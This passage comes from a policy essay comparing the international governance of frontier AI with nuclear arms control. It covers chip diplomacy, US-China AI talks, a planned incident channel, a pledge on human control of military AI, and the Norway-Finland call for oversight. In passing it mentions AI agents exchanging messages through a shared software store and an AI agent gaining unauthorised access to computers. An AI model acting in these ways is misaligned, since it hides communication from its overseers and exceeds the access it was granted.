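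The scheme has a problem that nuclear suppliers did not face to the same degree. AI models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded, so a country refused American chips can still run a free Chinese model on whatever chips it has. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing nations, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. These offers resemble Atoms for Peace, but they do not include inspections.

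Chips may also become less useful in bargaining with China itself. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200 chips, though he thought its own chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has better chips to offer, but Beijing prefers not to depend on them.

A club of chip-producing countries would also revive the old complaint about inequality. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz discusses, suggest an "NPT+" in which a limited number of countries would hold advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits with the rest. Countries without frontier developers might accept this if they received reliable access and a say in the rules. They would have good reason to distrust a vague promise, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised disarmament and little followed.

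### Helping a rival be safe

Governments can sometimes reduce a danger without inspecting each other. In the early 1960s the United States developed locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials described the idea publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it, since an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

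The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including cases where it failed. According to Hatz, Ding found that complexity and trust matter most. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated system requires engineers from both sides to work together, and each side risks revealing how its weapons work.

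Some AI safety knowledge is safer to share with a rival than the rest. An American laboratory could tell a Chinese one that AI agents had used a shared software store to exchange messages, and the Chinese laboratory could check its own systems the same day. But showing how a safeguard works inside a particular model might require access to the weights or training methods, which could help the recipient build a stronger model. Cooperation is therefore most likely on warnings and general testing methods. Companies would have to decide what they could reveal, because they hold most of the relevant knowledge, whereas government laboratories held it in the American and Soviet nuclear programs.

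### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump met Xi in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue".

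On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety rules but not what the rules were. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account,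 quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes further than one in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping the promise. A human with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software still counts as "involved", and an outside observer cannot tell from a missile's flight whether anyone approved it. The pledge is a rule on behaviour, of the kind Vaynman and Volpe suggest for dead-zone technologies, so a violation might be discovered only after an attack.

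The incident channel could be more useful, but the two governments have not published the details it needs. By 17 November they had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

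Triolo's trigger would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, while Chan's might not have. A low threshold would produce earlier warnings but also more reports that a rival could use to learn about a company's weaknesses.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar question in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That is a high threshold, but officials on both sides knew what it covered.

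### A proposal without the leading powers

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway and Finland launched in September 2026, is more ambitious. It proposes an institution that would bring governments together when AI passed agreed levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, Anews reports. The call also asks companies to let qualified outsiders test their models before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

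The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa are among the signatories of a call for global oversight of frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing at the launch. The call creates no legal duties and does not say what level of capability would trigger a meeting.

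Few of the signatories could put much pressure on the countries that stayed out. The important exceptions are the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, and the European Union, whose Commission president signed and which can set conditions for selling AI in its market. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are essential to the chip industry, did not sign. In 1946 the United States, which had the bomb, proposed international control and the Soviet Union refused. This time the proposal comes from countries with few frontier developers, and neither leading power has signed.

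The United States has been building a different group. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and Singapore, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. These countries have more control over chips, so their arrangement resembles the restrictive half of "Chips for Peace". Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both texts, which suggests that some governments see no conflict between joining an American supply network and asking for a UN institution.

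Four days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. His administration has preferred a voluntary accord with American AI companies, which does not bind foreign ones.

The UN has made more progress on studying AI than on controlling it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel published a brief on safety and the loss of human control on the day of the Norwegian-Finnish launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general,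 endorsed the proposed institution and urged experts from AI companies to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

Governments have not yet agreed on the danger of AI. A scientific panel could help them agree, but it cannot make the danger as plain as Hiroshima made the danger of the atomic bomb. It also depends on companies for much of its evidence about the newest models.

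### The case against expecting a treaty

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They argue that the value of AI, by contrast, rises by degrees, and that an old model gives its owner little advantage over a rival with a new one.

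A government that renounced the bomb in 1968 therefore knew roughly what it was giving up, whereas one that accepted a limit on AI today could not know what it would be giving up in five years, in medicine and industry as well as in war. But a small violation of an AI agreement would usually bring a smaller advantage than a single hidden bomb, so governments might accept less certain verification, unless they believed that a slight lead in AI could quickly become decisive. Some leading developers do believe this, because they expect AI systems to speed up the design of their successors.

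Other sceptics doubt China's motives. A writer for NIPP, an American defence research institute, argues that China uses the language of cooperation to build institutions in which it sets the rules. Chinese officials could make a similar accusation about an American chip alliance. Both suspicions have some basis, because a government can sincerely fear an accident and still prefer rules that favour its own companies. Similar suspicion helped defeat the Baruch Plan, even though the danger from nuclear weapons was real.

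Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations can support. According to VOA, he told a meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. China therefore has little reason to accept a freeze, while the United States fears that any pause would let China catch up.

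Events in November fit his assessment. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before Trump left the Shenzhen summit with a promise on military AI, and neither government let the controls block the promise. The superpowers did much the same in 1971, when they signed the agreement on nuclear accidents while both were still adding warheads to their missiles.
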